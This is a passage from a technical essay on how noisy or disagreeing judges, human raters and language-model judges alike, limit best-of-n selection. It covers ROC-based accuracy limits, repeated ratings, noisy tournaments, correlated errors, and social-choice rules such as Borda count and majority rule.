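Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to text from a chat model. This is mildly reassuring, but the theorem is about the errors in the scores, which they didn't measure separately. For human rankers, we can learn almost nothing about the tail of the errors from an agreement rate, because nearly all of the pairs used to compute it are ordinary ones.

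### Right-or-wrong answers

In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) work out how close an imperfect ranker gets to 100% accuracy when every answer is either correct or incorrect. They imagine a pass mark on the ranker's scores. Let T be the share of correct answers that pass and F the share of incorrect answers that pass. Plotting T against F as the pass mark moves from strict to lenient gives the ROC curve.

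Only the strict end of this curve matters at very large n, because the winner's score is then extremely high. If T and F both shrink to zero as the mark becomes stricter, and the curve leaves the origin with slope T′(0), accuracy approaches

limit = b·T′(0) / (b·T′(0) + 1 − b)

where b is the base model's accuracy. The slope is the ratio of T to F at the strictest marks. If some mark lets through a share of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones, the limit is 100%.

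For a judge who says only "pass" or "fail", the slope is T/F and the limit becomes bT / (bT + (1 − b)F), which is how *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) writes it. This is the share of passed answers that are correct. Suppose 30% of the base model's answers are correct and the judge is right 88.7% of the time on correct and incorrect answers alike, the accuracy that constant flips imply at 80% agreement. Of 1,000 answers, she passes 266 of the 300 correct ones and 79 of the 700 incorrect ones. About 77% of the answers she passes are correct, and accuracy can't rise above that. More samples make it more likely that at least one answer passes, but they don't help her choose among those that do.

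A judge who gives finer scores can do much better. Imagine one whose scores have normal noise of equal size for correct and incorrect answers, and who also ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 88.7% of the time. With the same 30% base accuracy, the results are:

| n | Perfect judge | Pass/fail judge | Judge with normally distributed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 46% | 46% |
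| 4 | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| 8 | 94% | 75% | 79% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 77% | 89% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 77% | 98% |
| Limit | 100% | 77% | 100% |

With up to four samples, the two imperfect judges produce practically indistinguishable results. The best-of-2 result depends only on how often a judge ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, and both judges do so equally often. They differ in how they treat the answers they rate highest. The pass/fail judge gives every passed answer the same verdict, including the wrong ones, while the other judge gives its highest scores almost entirely to correct answers.

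Dorner and colleagues prove that, in general, accuracy at small n doesn't determine accuracy at large n. For any ranker whose accuracy approaches a limit below 100%, and any number of samples already tried, there are two other rankers whose results up to that point are as close as you like to the first one's. With more samples, the accuracy of one approaches 100% and that of the other approaches zero. The fall to zero is impossible if the ROC curve is concave (its slope never increases as the pass mark becomes more lenient), because then more samples never reduce accuracy, but early results still put no useful upper limit on later ones.

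The same thing happened in their experiments, where language models scored answers to school-level maths problems from GSM8K, a standard test set. On one question, they drew 1,000 answers from a small model and had several other models score them. Best-of-n accuracy was almost the same for all the scoring models up to n = 3, and then diverged. Across the whole test set, 4-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter rankers did equally well with few samples, but their accuracy differed with more. Although these rankers were language models, the theorem applies to any source of scores, including people.

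Accuracy can also rise and then fall. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study rankers whose scores are normally distributed, with separate averages and spreads for correct and incorrect answers. With few samples, the averages decide the outcome, so best-of-2 beats a single sample whenever correct answers score higher on average. With many samples the spreads decide it. If incorrect answers have the wider spread, the highest score eventually belongs to an incorrect one, and accuracy falls towards zero. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

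n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 · (difference in spreads)²) )

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, with standard deviations of 1.0 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones. The highest-scoring incorrect answer is then expected to catch up with the highest-scoring correct one at about 260 samples. This is a rough guide to when noisy ranking becomes a serious problem, and accuracy may peak at a much smaller n.

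A pass/fail judge can reach the limit with fewer samples by reading answers one at a time and stopping at the first that passes. Dorner and colleagues show that stopping at a pass mark has the same limiting accuracy as best-of-n, and that it is at least as accurate for the same average number of samples if the ROC curve is concave. In the example above, the judge would read 2.9 answers on average and be right 77% of the time, compared with 64% for best-of-4.

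## Can more judgements per output remove the noise?

Extra judgements reduce errors that vary from one judgement to the next, but not errors that recur. If annotators agree on 80% of pairs and err independently at a constant rate, a majority of three is wrong 3.5% of the time, compared with 11.3% for one person. But an editor with limited reading time usually gains more from one opinion on each of many summaries than from several opinions on a few. The exception is when annotators agree so rarely that a single opinion carries little information.

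### Majority votes and average scores

Three judges reach the wrong verdict when at least two of them err:

majority error = 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

With ε at 11.3%, this gives an error rate of 3.5%, and the same calculation for five judges gives 1.2%. Adding only a second judge leaves the error rate at ε, because the editor has to toss a coin when the two disagree.

This reasoning follows Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), which assumes that voters err independently and that each is right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, majority voting lowers accuracy to 35% with three voters and 27% with nine.

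Constant flips also make voting look better than it is. Thurstone judges err mostly on close pairs, and on a close pair the whole panel is nearly tossing coins. Here are the average error rates at 80% agreement:

| Judges | Constant flips, majority vote | Thurstone, majority vote | Thurstone, average of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 8.1% | 6.8% |

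Most of the errors that remain in the Thurstone columns do little harm because they are between summaries of similar quality. Averaging scores does better than voting because a vote discards how strongly each judge preferred the winner.

For averaged scores, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychometrics gives the reliability of k ratings:

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

It follows from the fact that averaging k independent ratings divides the noise variance by k. The expected gain under normal noise is then √ρ_k · m_n. For 16 summaries:

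| Ratings per summary | Reliability at 80% agreement | Gain | Reliability at 63% agreement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.59 | 0.40 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 0.77 | 1.55 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.77 | 1 | 1.77 |

Two extra ratings of every summary add 0.33 standard deviations to the gain when annotator agreement is 63%, but only 0.11 when it is 80%, because there is little noise left to remove. It takes six or seven annotators at 63% agreement to match one at 80%.

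*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people rate drawings for creativity, uses the formula to decide how many raters to hire. In an earlier collection of drawings, two raters' creativity scores correlated at only 0.39, but the average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84. Five ratings would have been enough to reach the benchmark's target of 0.75.

Averaging also raises the ceiling on the gain under Gumbel noise. The ceiling is 1/λ for one rating and k/λ for the average of k, because the average is off by a given amount only if the individual errors sum to k times that amount. At 80% agreement, three ratings raise the ceiling from about 2.5 standard deviations to 7.6, far more than any practical number of samples could reach. At 63%, they raise it from 0.96 to 2.9, which makes repeated ratings much more valuable than they appear in the table above.

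### Finding the best of n by comparing pairs

People who compare pairs don't produce scores to average, so the editor has to decide which pairs to compare and how often. In a knockout tournament, she pairs the summaries at random, keeps the winner of each pair and repeats until one is left.

Let F be the chance that a summary still in the tournament lies at or below some percentile u of the base model's outputs. In a match between two such summaries, the better one lies at or below u with probability F², and the worse one with probability 2F − F². With one judgement per match, the better one advances with probability 1 − ε. For the winners, therefore,

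F_next = (1 − ε)F² + ε(2F − F²) = (1 − 2ε)F² + 2εF

F starts equal to u, and each round applies the recursion once. At 80% agreement, the winner of four outputs after two rounds beats a fresh output 74.3% of the time, compared with 73.0% if the four are compared one after another. With a perfect ranker, the winner would beat a fresh output 80% of the time.

If a small share t of the entrants are exceptional, the recursion gives a share of about 2(1 − ε)t among the winners of a round. A perfect ranker doubles the share in every round, while this one multiplies it by 1.77. After four rounds, the chance of getting an exceptional summary is about 9.9 times that of a single draw instead of 16 times, so 16 entrants with this ranker give about the same chance as ten with a perfect one.

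The editor can ask for several votes per match and vary the number by round. Extra votes add few judgements in the final, which has one match, but many in the first round, which has n/2. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) describes a tournament with one game per match in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. It uses about three judgements per entrant, however many entrants there are. With 1,024 summaries and constant flips at 80% agreement, the true best summary wins 84% of the time. Three votes in every match use almost exactly the same number of judgements, about 3,050, but the best summary then wins only 70% of the time.

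Feige and colleagues prove that finding the best of n items with failure probability δ takes a number of comparisons proportional to n log(1/δ), and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Best-of-n needs only the winner, so it avoids the larger number of comparisons needed to rank all n items, which is proportional to n log(n/δ).

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, found the constant. When δ is very small, the best possible method needs on average about

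n log(1/δ) / D, where D = (1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε)

comparisons. For a 99% chance of finding the best summary, that is roughly 2.9 comparisons per summary at 80% agreement and 8.0 at 63%. These are approximations, since the formula is exact only as δ shrinks to zero. The minimum they prove without that approximation is 2.0 and 5.6.

All of this assumes that every comparison is right with some fixed probability above a half. If two summaries are almost equal, no practical number of votes will separate them, and it hardly matters which one wins. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, therefore aim for a near-best item, one that the true best would beat with probability no more than ½ + t. Their knockout needs on the order of (n/t²) log(1/δ) comparisons, which is also optimal up to a constant and is fewer than an earlier method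 needed by a factor of about log n. They assume that a wider gap in rank never makes a comparison less reliable. They also assume that, for any three items in rank order, the first's advantage over the third is at most its advantage over the second plus the second's advantage over the third. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model satisfies both conditions.

The constants are too large for this method to be used with human judges. With t = 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, the algorithm allows over 4,000 judgements for a single first-round match. It stops early when one item is clearly ahead, but comparing two similar summaries could take most of those judgements.

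### Right-or-wrong answers

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, apply the knockout to problems whose answers are simply correct or incorrect. One language model writes N answers and judges each match K times. They make two assumptions about the problem:

- The model writes a correct answer with some probability p_gen above zero.
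- For every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, each judgement independently picks the correct one with probability at least p_comp, which is above a half.

The chance of returning a wrong answer is then at most

(1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · exp(−2K(p_comp − ½)²)

The first term is the chance that no answer is correct, and the second bounds the chance that a correct answer loses on the way to the final. The overall bound falls exponentially as N and K grow together, and the method requires at most (K + 1)N calls to the model.

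They also prove that K can stay fixed, even at one. Their recursion for the share p of correct answers in each round is the one above with F = 1 − p:

p_next = p + (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p)

Suppose 30% of the answers in a knockout are correct, and the judge picks the wrong answer in 11.3% of the pairs that contain one correct and one wrong answer. The winner is correct 66% of the time with four answers, 94% with 16 and 98% with 32. The knockout can exceed the 77% limit of the pass/fail judge with the same error rate because a wrong answer has to win by chance again in every round.

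The 32-answer tournament takes 31 judgements. With 16 answers, the exponential bound guarantees about the same accuracy only if each match gets roughly 20 judgements, or 300 in all. The bound is loose, but the comparison still suggests that adding answers can overcome noise with fewer judgements than adding votes to each match.

### More outputs or more raters?

Suppose the editor's colleagues can give 60 ratings in total. She can have them rate 60 summaries once each, or fewer summaries several times. Under Thurstone noise, the expected gains are:

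| Summaries × ratings of each | 80% agreement | 72% agreement | 63% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 1 | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.46 |
| 30 × 2 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 1.54 |
| 20 × 3 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.52 |
| 12 × 5 | 1.59 | 1.54 | 1.43 |

At 80% agreement, 60 summaries with one rating each clearly beat 20 with three. At 63%, three ratings each do slightly better than one, and two do slightly better than three. With 60 ratings in total, collecting a second rating per summary is better than rating more summaries once when agreement is below about 69%. This threshold rises with the number of ratings available, because each doubling of n adds less than the one before. It is about 60% with 16 ratings and about 72% with 128.

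Comparisons show the same pattern. Fifteen judgements are enough for a knockout of 16 summaries with one vote per match, or a knockout of four with five votes per match. At 80% agreement with constant flips, the first has a true win rate of 89% and the second 79%. Even a perfect ranker gets only 80% from four summaries, so better judging could not bring the second up to the first.

These calculations ignore the cost of generating summaries, which is small compared with the cost of human ratings. They also assume that every summary gets the same number of ratings. An editor can do better by first collecting one rating for each of the 60 summaries, which is enough to rule out most of them, and then collecting more ratings only for the leaders.

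Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study this problem for pools such as job applicants and award nominees. Their method starts mainly with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which are easy to collect but coarse, and moves towards pairwise comparisons among the items near the cut-off. It measures failure by how much quality is lost in the final selection, so picking a close second counts as a small mistake. They found that the obvious rule, choosing whichever evaluation would most improve the selection if it were the last, works badly early on. That rule gives no value to an evaluation that can't change the current leaders by itself, even if it would show where to look next. In simulations, their method performed better than the few existing alternatives.

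*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) simulates a method that reduces the number of comparisons by choosing them one at a time. With 15 options, which form 105 possible pairs, the method used 45 comparisons and found the best option in 86%, 75% and 65% of runs at three levels of noise. Making all 105 comparisons gave 86%, 76% and 68%.

Developers who use language models as judges face the same choice. *BOSS* (2026) sets one budget for sampling and judging, and uses what is left after sampling to compare the most frequent answers repeatedly, deciding each comparison by majority vote.

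### Advice from research on benchmarks

There is a larger literature on how many people should label each item in a test set, but its findings conflict, and most of them concern a different goal.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, study how best to distribute a fixed number of noisy labels across items to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate. They prove that one label per item is best when the total number of labels is large enough. They conjecture that this holds for any number of labels, and they found no exception in a numerical search over more than four billion settings.

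At 80% agreement, taking the majority of three labels enlarges the measured difference between the classifiers by a factor of 1.2, since 1 − 2ε rises from 0.77 to 0.93. Labelling three times as many items instead shrinks the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. The gain from majority voting never exceeds a factor of 1.5, even when labels are barely better than chance. Labelling more items may not be better if the labelling errors favour the worse classifier, or if unlabelled items are expensive.

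*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from real ratings. Studies that rated n documents once produced more stable rankings than studies that rated half as many twice. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which aimed to predict how a whole panel would vote, spreading labels across items beat concentrating them at all 15 budgets tested. A second extra vote on an item also gave less than half as much information as the first.

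Other work recommends many more raters. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models using data on toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety. For every dataset, at least one measure gave reliable results with 1,000 total ratings or fewer, almost always with more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of ratings per item for one safety dataset rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation tracked each rater's behaviour across items.

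Much of the conflict between studies comes from differences in what they measure. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) explain that more items help measure how often a model matches the majority, while more raters help measure how well it reproduces the whole range of opinion.

In a benchmark, only the average matters, so errors on different items partly cancel. This is why one label per item works better there, however noisy the labels are. The editor keeps one summary, so nothing cancels an error in judging it. More summaries help her because each is another chance of something excellent, but when agreement is low, that benefit no longer outweighs the noise. The benchmark advice does apply to someone testing whether best-of-n works at all, for whom one verdict on each of 300 prompts is normally better than three verdicts on each of 100.

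### Errors that recur

Everything so far assumes that each new judgement brings a new error. Whether it does depends on whom the editor asks. For the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, about 57% of the noise variance was persistent under the Thurstone model. With noise like theirs, one judgement of each of 16 summaries gains 1.41 standard deviations. If the same person judges each summary three times, the gain rises to 1.49, and no number of repeats can take it past 1.53. Three different people judging once each gain 1.62, because one person's fixed errors are new noise when somebody else judges. (This counts every stable difference between people as error, although some of it is taste.)

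In the extreme case, repeating a question always gives the same answer. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (2018) states that repeating a comparison is then useless. When repetition does work, a multiple of log n answers per question is enough to sort n items. In Braverman and Mossel's model, each pair has only one answer, which is right more often than not and independent of the others. The best available estimate is therefore the order that contradicts the fewest answers.

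They prove that this order is close to the true order. The displacements of all n items add up to at most a constant multiple of n, so a typical item is off by a few places, and with high probability none is off by more than a constant multiple of log n. These errors matter little for selection, because among a thousand outputs, being a few places from the top barely affects the win rate.

Comparing every pair of 16 summaries once takes 120 judgements. If 11.3% of judgements are wrong, the best summary wins 13.3 of its 15 comparisons on average, the second best wins 12.5, and a middling one wins about half. Ranking the summaries by wins will often mix up the best two but will rarely put a middling one first. A middling summary could catch up only if about six of the seven or eight comparisons it should lose were judged wrongly.

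The protection from multiple comparisons depends on errors being independent across pairs. If annotators missed a flaw in one summary, they would overrate it in all 15 of its comparisons, and adding more opponents would not correct the mistake.

Judges who get particular match-ups wrong fall between these cases. *Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a mathematics competition, where the correct answer to a problem was 254. The language model acting as judge gave 254 only a 0.4 chance of being better than 128, a wrong answer, so a knockout eliminated 254 in the second round. A method that combined the comparisons among all the candidates chose 254. For such cases, Chen and colleagues propose a league that compares each answer with several random opponents and chooses the one with the highest average win rate. The league tolerates some systematic errors,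 provided that some correct answer has a higher average win rate than every incorrect one, but it still chooses a wrong answer if the judge favours that answer against every opponent.

Asking more people doesn't help with errors that they share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for a panel of nine language models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. The number of independent votes that k such judges are worth is

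k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. For this panel it comes to 2.2, and an unlimited panel with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6.

Asking judges different questions may reduce the overlap. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) ran knockout tournaments of eight answers. The judges were again language models, and each compared answers on one aspect, such as logical soundness. This chose better answers than repeatedly asking a judge a general question with the same amount of compute, plausibly because judges looking for different faults miss different things.

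φ is hard to measure for human panels because it requires knowing the right answers. Saunders and colleagues knew them for summaries with planted flaws, and unaided labellers usually missed those flaws. If such shared mistakes caused a quarter of the shared variation in annotators' scores, and quality caused the rest, even an unlimited panel would gain only 1.53 standard deviations from 16 summaries, compared with 1.77 for a perfect ranker. The panel's agreement rate would not reveal the problem.

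## What limit remains when people want different things?

If people want different things, no single output suits all of them, and a larger panel can't change that. When annotators agree on 80% of pairs and disagree only because their tastes differ, the more popular of two outputs suits between 80% and 88.7% of people on average. Choosing separately for each person would avoid this limit, but results from real people are mixed.

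### Two readings of one agreement rate

Suppose 11.3% of readers prefer long summaries, the rest prefer short ones, and nobody makes mistakes. If two random readers each compare a long summary with a short one, both choose the short one 78.7% of the time and both choose the long one 1.3% of the time. They therefore agree 80% of the time, the same rate as if all readers had the same taste but flipped 11.3% of their answers at random.

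The two cases differ in what the choice is worth and in what a panel adds:

| Cause of the disagreement | Measure of success | One random ranker | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | The choice is right | 88.7% | 100% |
| Opposite tastes | A random reader prefers the choice | 80% | 88.7% |

Majority voting removes random errors. It also helps when readers have opposite tastes, because it stops an occasional annotator who prefers long summaries from choosing for everyone else. But the panel then picks the short summary every time, and 11.3% of readers would always have preferred the long one.

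The agreement rate doesn't show who those readers are. The same people may lose on every prompt, or everyone may lose on about one prompt in nine. Labels that identify the annotator can distinguish these cases. If a fixed minority has the opposite taste on every prompt, two annotators agree on either every pair of responses or none. If the minority changes from prompt to prompt, any two annotators agree on about 80% of pairs.

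### The ceiling on the share of people satisfied

For one pair of outputs, let p be the share of people who prefer the more popular one. No choice between the two can satisfy more than this share of people. Two random people agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)², which is the constant-flip formula with p in place of 1 − ε. Solving for p gives the ceiling, ½ + ½√(2a − 1).

Real prompts have different splits. Call 2p − 1 the lead of the more popular output, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous one. The ceiling averaged over prompts is ½ plus half the average lead. The agreement rate reveals only the average *squared* lead, which is 2a − 1. An average can't exceed the square root of the average square, and a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square. Therefore

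a ≤ average ceiling ≤ ½ + ½√(2a − 1)

| Agreement rate | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 75% | 75% | 85.4% |
| 72% | 72% | 83.2% |
| 63% | 63% | 75.5% |

The value is highest when every prompt has the same split and lowest when people are unanimous on some prompts and evenly divided on the others, where any choice disappoints half the people.

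We need many labels per prompt to locate the ceiling within this range. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Even ten labels exaggerate the larger camp's lead. If opinion is evenly divided, the larger camp in a sample of ten averages 62% by chance.

With more than two outputs, far fewer people may get their favourite. In the 2019 summarisation project, a researcher and a labeller picked the same summary out of four 46% of the time. If they had been two random members of one population and had differed only in taste, choosing one summary for everyone could have given between 46% and 65% of people their favourite. Counting only favourites is a harsh standard, since many of the others might be content with their second choice.

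The average gain in quality is more forgiving. Suppose each person's valuations of the outputs are normally distributed, and any two people's valuations have correlation ρ, which we get from the agreement rate as before. A very large panel's average score has a correlation of √ρ with any one person's valuations, so its choice gains that person √ρ · m_n on average. A choice by one random stranger gains ρ · m_n. For 16 outputs, in standard deviations of the person's own valuations:

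| Agreement rate | A stranger chooses | A very large panel chooses | The person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.43 | 1.59 | 1.77 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 1.49 | 1.77 |
| 72% | 1.13 | 1.41 | 1.77 |
| 63% | 0.70 | 1.11 | 1.77 |

The panel's column contains the same values as the table for a single Thurstone ranker with 16 samples. These values are what one ranker achieves when the disagreement is noise, but they are the most that any number of rankers can achieve when it comes from differences in taste.

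### When no output is the best

So far, "the majority's favourite" has had a clear meaning. With three or more outputs it may not. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the classic example, known as a Condorcet cycle. Three equal groups of readers rank summaries A, B and C:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
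| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three equal groups of readers rank summaries A, B and C. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every summary loses to another by two to one, even though each reader's ranking is consistent.

If a panel compares the summaries in sequence and keeps the majority's choice each time, the last summary it reads wins. A beats B and then loses to C, but if B and C go first, B wins and then loses to A. The panel's choice also gains nothing on average. Each summary has a win rate of exactly 50% across all readers against a random member of the three, whereas a reader who chose alone would get 83% by their own ranking.

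Liu and colleagues prove that a scoring system can match every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycles. When they randomly drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three outputs, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. As the number of outputs grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1, provided there are at least three labellers and no output is more than a fixed factor more attractive than another.

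A cycle among mediocre outputs does no harm to best-of-n as long as some output beats every other by majority. In another of their examples, a fourth output narrowly beats all three members of a cycle, so it is the obvious choice. Liu and colleagues show that the chance of having such a winner also falls to zero as the number of outputs grows, at a rate of about 1/√n with three labellers and closer to 1/n with many. But their assumption limits how far the best output can stand out, so the result may not apply if a large batch sometimes contains an exceptional summary that nearly everyone likes.

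One person can have cyclic preferences too, if their criterion changes from pair to pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds cycles from three responses, each of which beats another on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness.

### What different voting rules choose

A group that wants one output therefore needs a rule for combining its members' preferences. Three are especially relevant here:

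- **Average score** picks the output with the highest average value to people.
- **Borda count** picks the output that wins the largest share of all individual comparisons with the alternatives.
- **Majority rule** picks the output that beats each of the others in a majority vote, if there is one.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. If mentioning the grants makes 80% of users worse off by one point and the other 20% better off by twenty, the average user gains 3.2 points. Majority rule and Borda count both leave the information out, because they count how many people prefer each answer, not how much it matters to them.

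In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, three equal groups value summaries of different lengths:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The short and long summaries tie on average score, but Borda count picks the medium one. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". Majority rule also picks the medium summary, since two thirds of people prefer it to either alternative, and it is nobody's least favourite. Whether this is mediocrity or a fair compromise depends on how much weight we give the scores of four.

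Borda count and majority rule can also disagree. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins seven individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so Borda count picks red even though three of the five people put blue first. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue would win by three to two. Because best-of-n draws its batch at random, the winner can depend on whether an output like green happens to be included.

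| Example | Average score | Borda count | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grants | Mention them | Leave them out | Leave them out |
| Summary length | Short or long | Medium | Medium |
| Colours | Depends on strength of preference | Red | Blue |
| A, B and C | Depends on strength of preference | Three-way tie | No winner |

Anyone who evaluates best-of-n by its win rate is in effect using the Borda count, because an output's Borda count is its win rate against fresh outputs from the base model, averaged over people. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons with the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula also ranks outputs by Borda count, given unlimited data and a score for each output that can vary independently. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, each output's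 predicted share of wins equals its observed share, and a higher score always means a higher predicted share. If developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, the model instead ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule.

Borda count depends on the alternatives, so changing the base model can change which output wins. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, estimating how much each political group valued each answer. Changing how often the alternatives appeared altered the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

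Ranking outputs by average score avoids this problem but requires information that comparisons don't contain. Siththaranjan et al. and Shirali et al. both prove that anonymous choices are not enough, in general, to determine which output has the higher average value. A 50–50 vote could mean that nobody cares or that two camps care intensely. Halpern et al. report that two comparisons from each person, instead of one, can be enough to distinguish such cases under mild conditions.

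*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a guarantee for Borda count when people value outputs between 0 and 1 and choose by the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula. If they choose an output they value at 1 over one they value at 0 in 88% of comparisons, the Borda winner has at least 58% of the highest achievable average value. If they do so in 99.3% of comparisons, the guarantee drops to 16%. The guarantee is weaker for more decisive people because a nearly certain choice carries little information about strength of preference.

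These are worst cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that Borda count and average score rank outputs identically when individuals' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every output. The normal model behind the table of gains meets this condition. The two rules rank outputs differently when some outputs are polarising and others are not.

### Noise or information?

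Developers who average away disagreement treat it as noise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that looks for cycles and other conflicts among labels, then corrects or down-weights those that contradict a trusted reward model. On subjective questions, its labels reached 84% agreement, compared with 76% for human annotation alone. That is an improvement if the labels it changed or down-weighted were mistakes, but removing minority opinions would also raise agreement.

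Other researchers regard disagreement as information about people. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) calls this view established for subjective tasks. It cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that people differ intrinsically about whether one sentence follows from another, and Aroyo and Welty's criticism of the assumption that each item has a single true label. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) warn in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that a reward model that assumes one kind of annotator can go badly wrong when there are several.

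Siththaranjan and colleagues show that some apparent noise has an identifiable cause. They trained models to predict a range of scores for each response in the Anthropic dataset, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The response explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. Much of the inconsistency in the combined data came from asking annotators different questions. The researchers already knew about this difference, however, and ordinary differences of taste may be harder to detect.

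If disagreement reflects stable tastes, a person's past choices should help predict their later ones. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this by modeling each person's scores with a shared part and a personal part. For 200 annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each, removing the personal part changed accuracy on new pairs by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The personal part also gave no reliable benefit on PRISM, which has far less data per person.

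The method can detect different tastes when they exist. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposite preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They also explain how a formatting error inflated the accuracy of LoRe, an earlier method for learning individual tastes. LoRe's published code formatted the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. Fixing this cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

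Defenders of the information view can reply that a null result from one method, on one reward model's representation of text, doesn't show that tastes are absent. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge this, and even when they planted tastes in simulated people, their method matched only about half of them to the right taste. Defenders can also argue, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* does, that tastes don't show up in standard datasets because the candidates are too similar. That paper's dataset has deliberately varied candidates for this reason, but the null result covers it too.

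*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) found a small personal signal by having language models imitate individual annotators. With eight examples of a person's own judgements, the models matched that person's labels about four percentage points more often than with eight examples from somebody else. The consensus of three annotators matched individuals' labels 77% to 80% of the time, compared with 49% to 53% for the imitation. But the consensus has an advantage in this comparison because it includes the individual's own vote. Three people picking at random among three equally likely answers would match their consensus 71% of the time.

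Even if disagreement is noise, dismissing bad annotators won't easily fix it. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of unreliable people.

The strongly opposed verdicts in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 suggest that people want different things, but little of the difference seems to come from general tastes that carry over from one prompt to the next. A reader may want a short summary of one article and a long summary of another, for reasons that no profile captures. The ceiling still applies to such preferences, and the only way past it is to ask the reader each time.

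### Choosing for a person or a group

Where tastes do carry over, a developer can score the same n outputs differently for each user. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learn a few basic scores, such as one for formality and one for length, from many people's choices. Each new user then compares some pairs of responses, and these comparisons determine the weight of each basic score for that user. In one set of experiments, the researchers used the resulting personal score to choose the winner in best-of-n.

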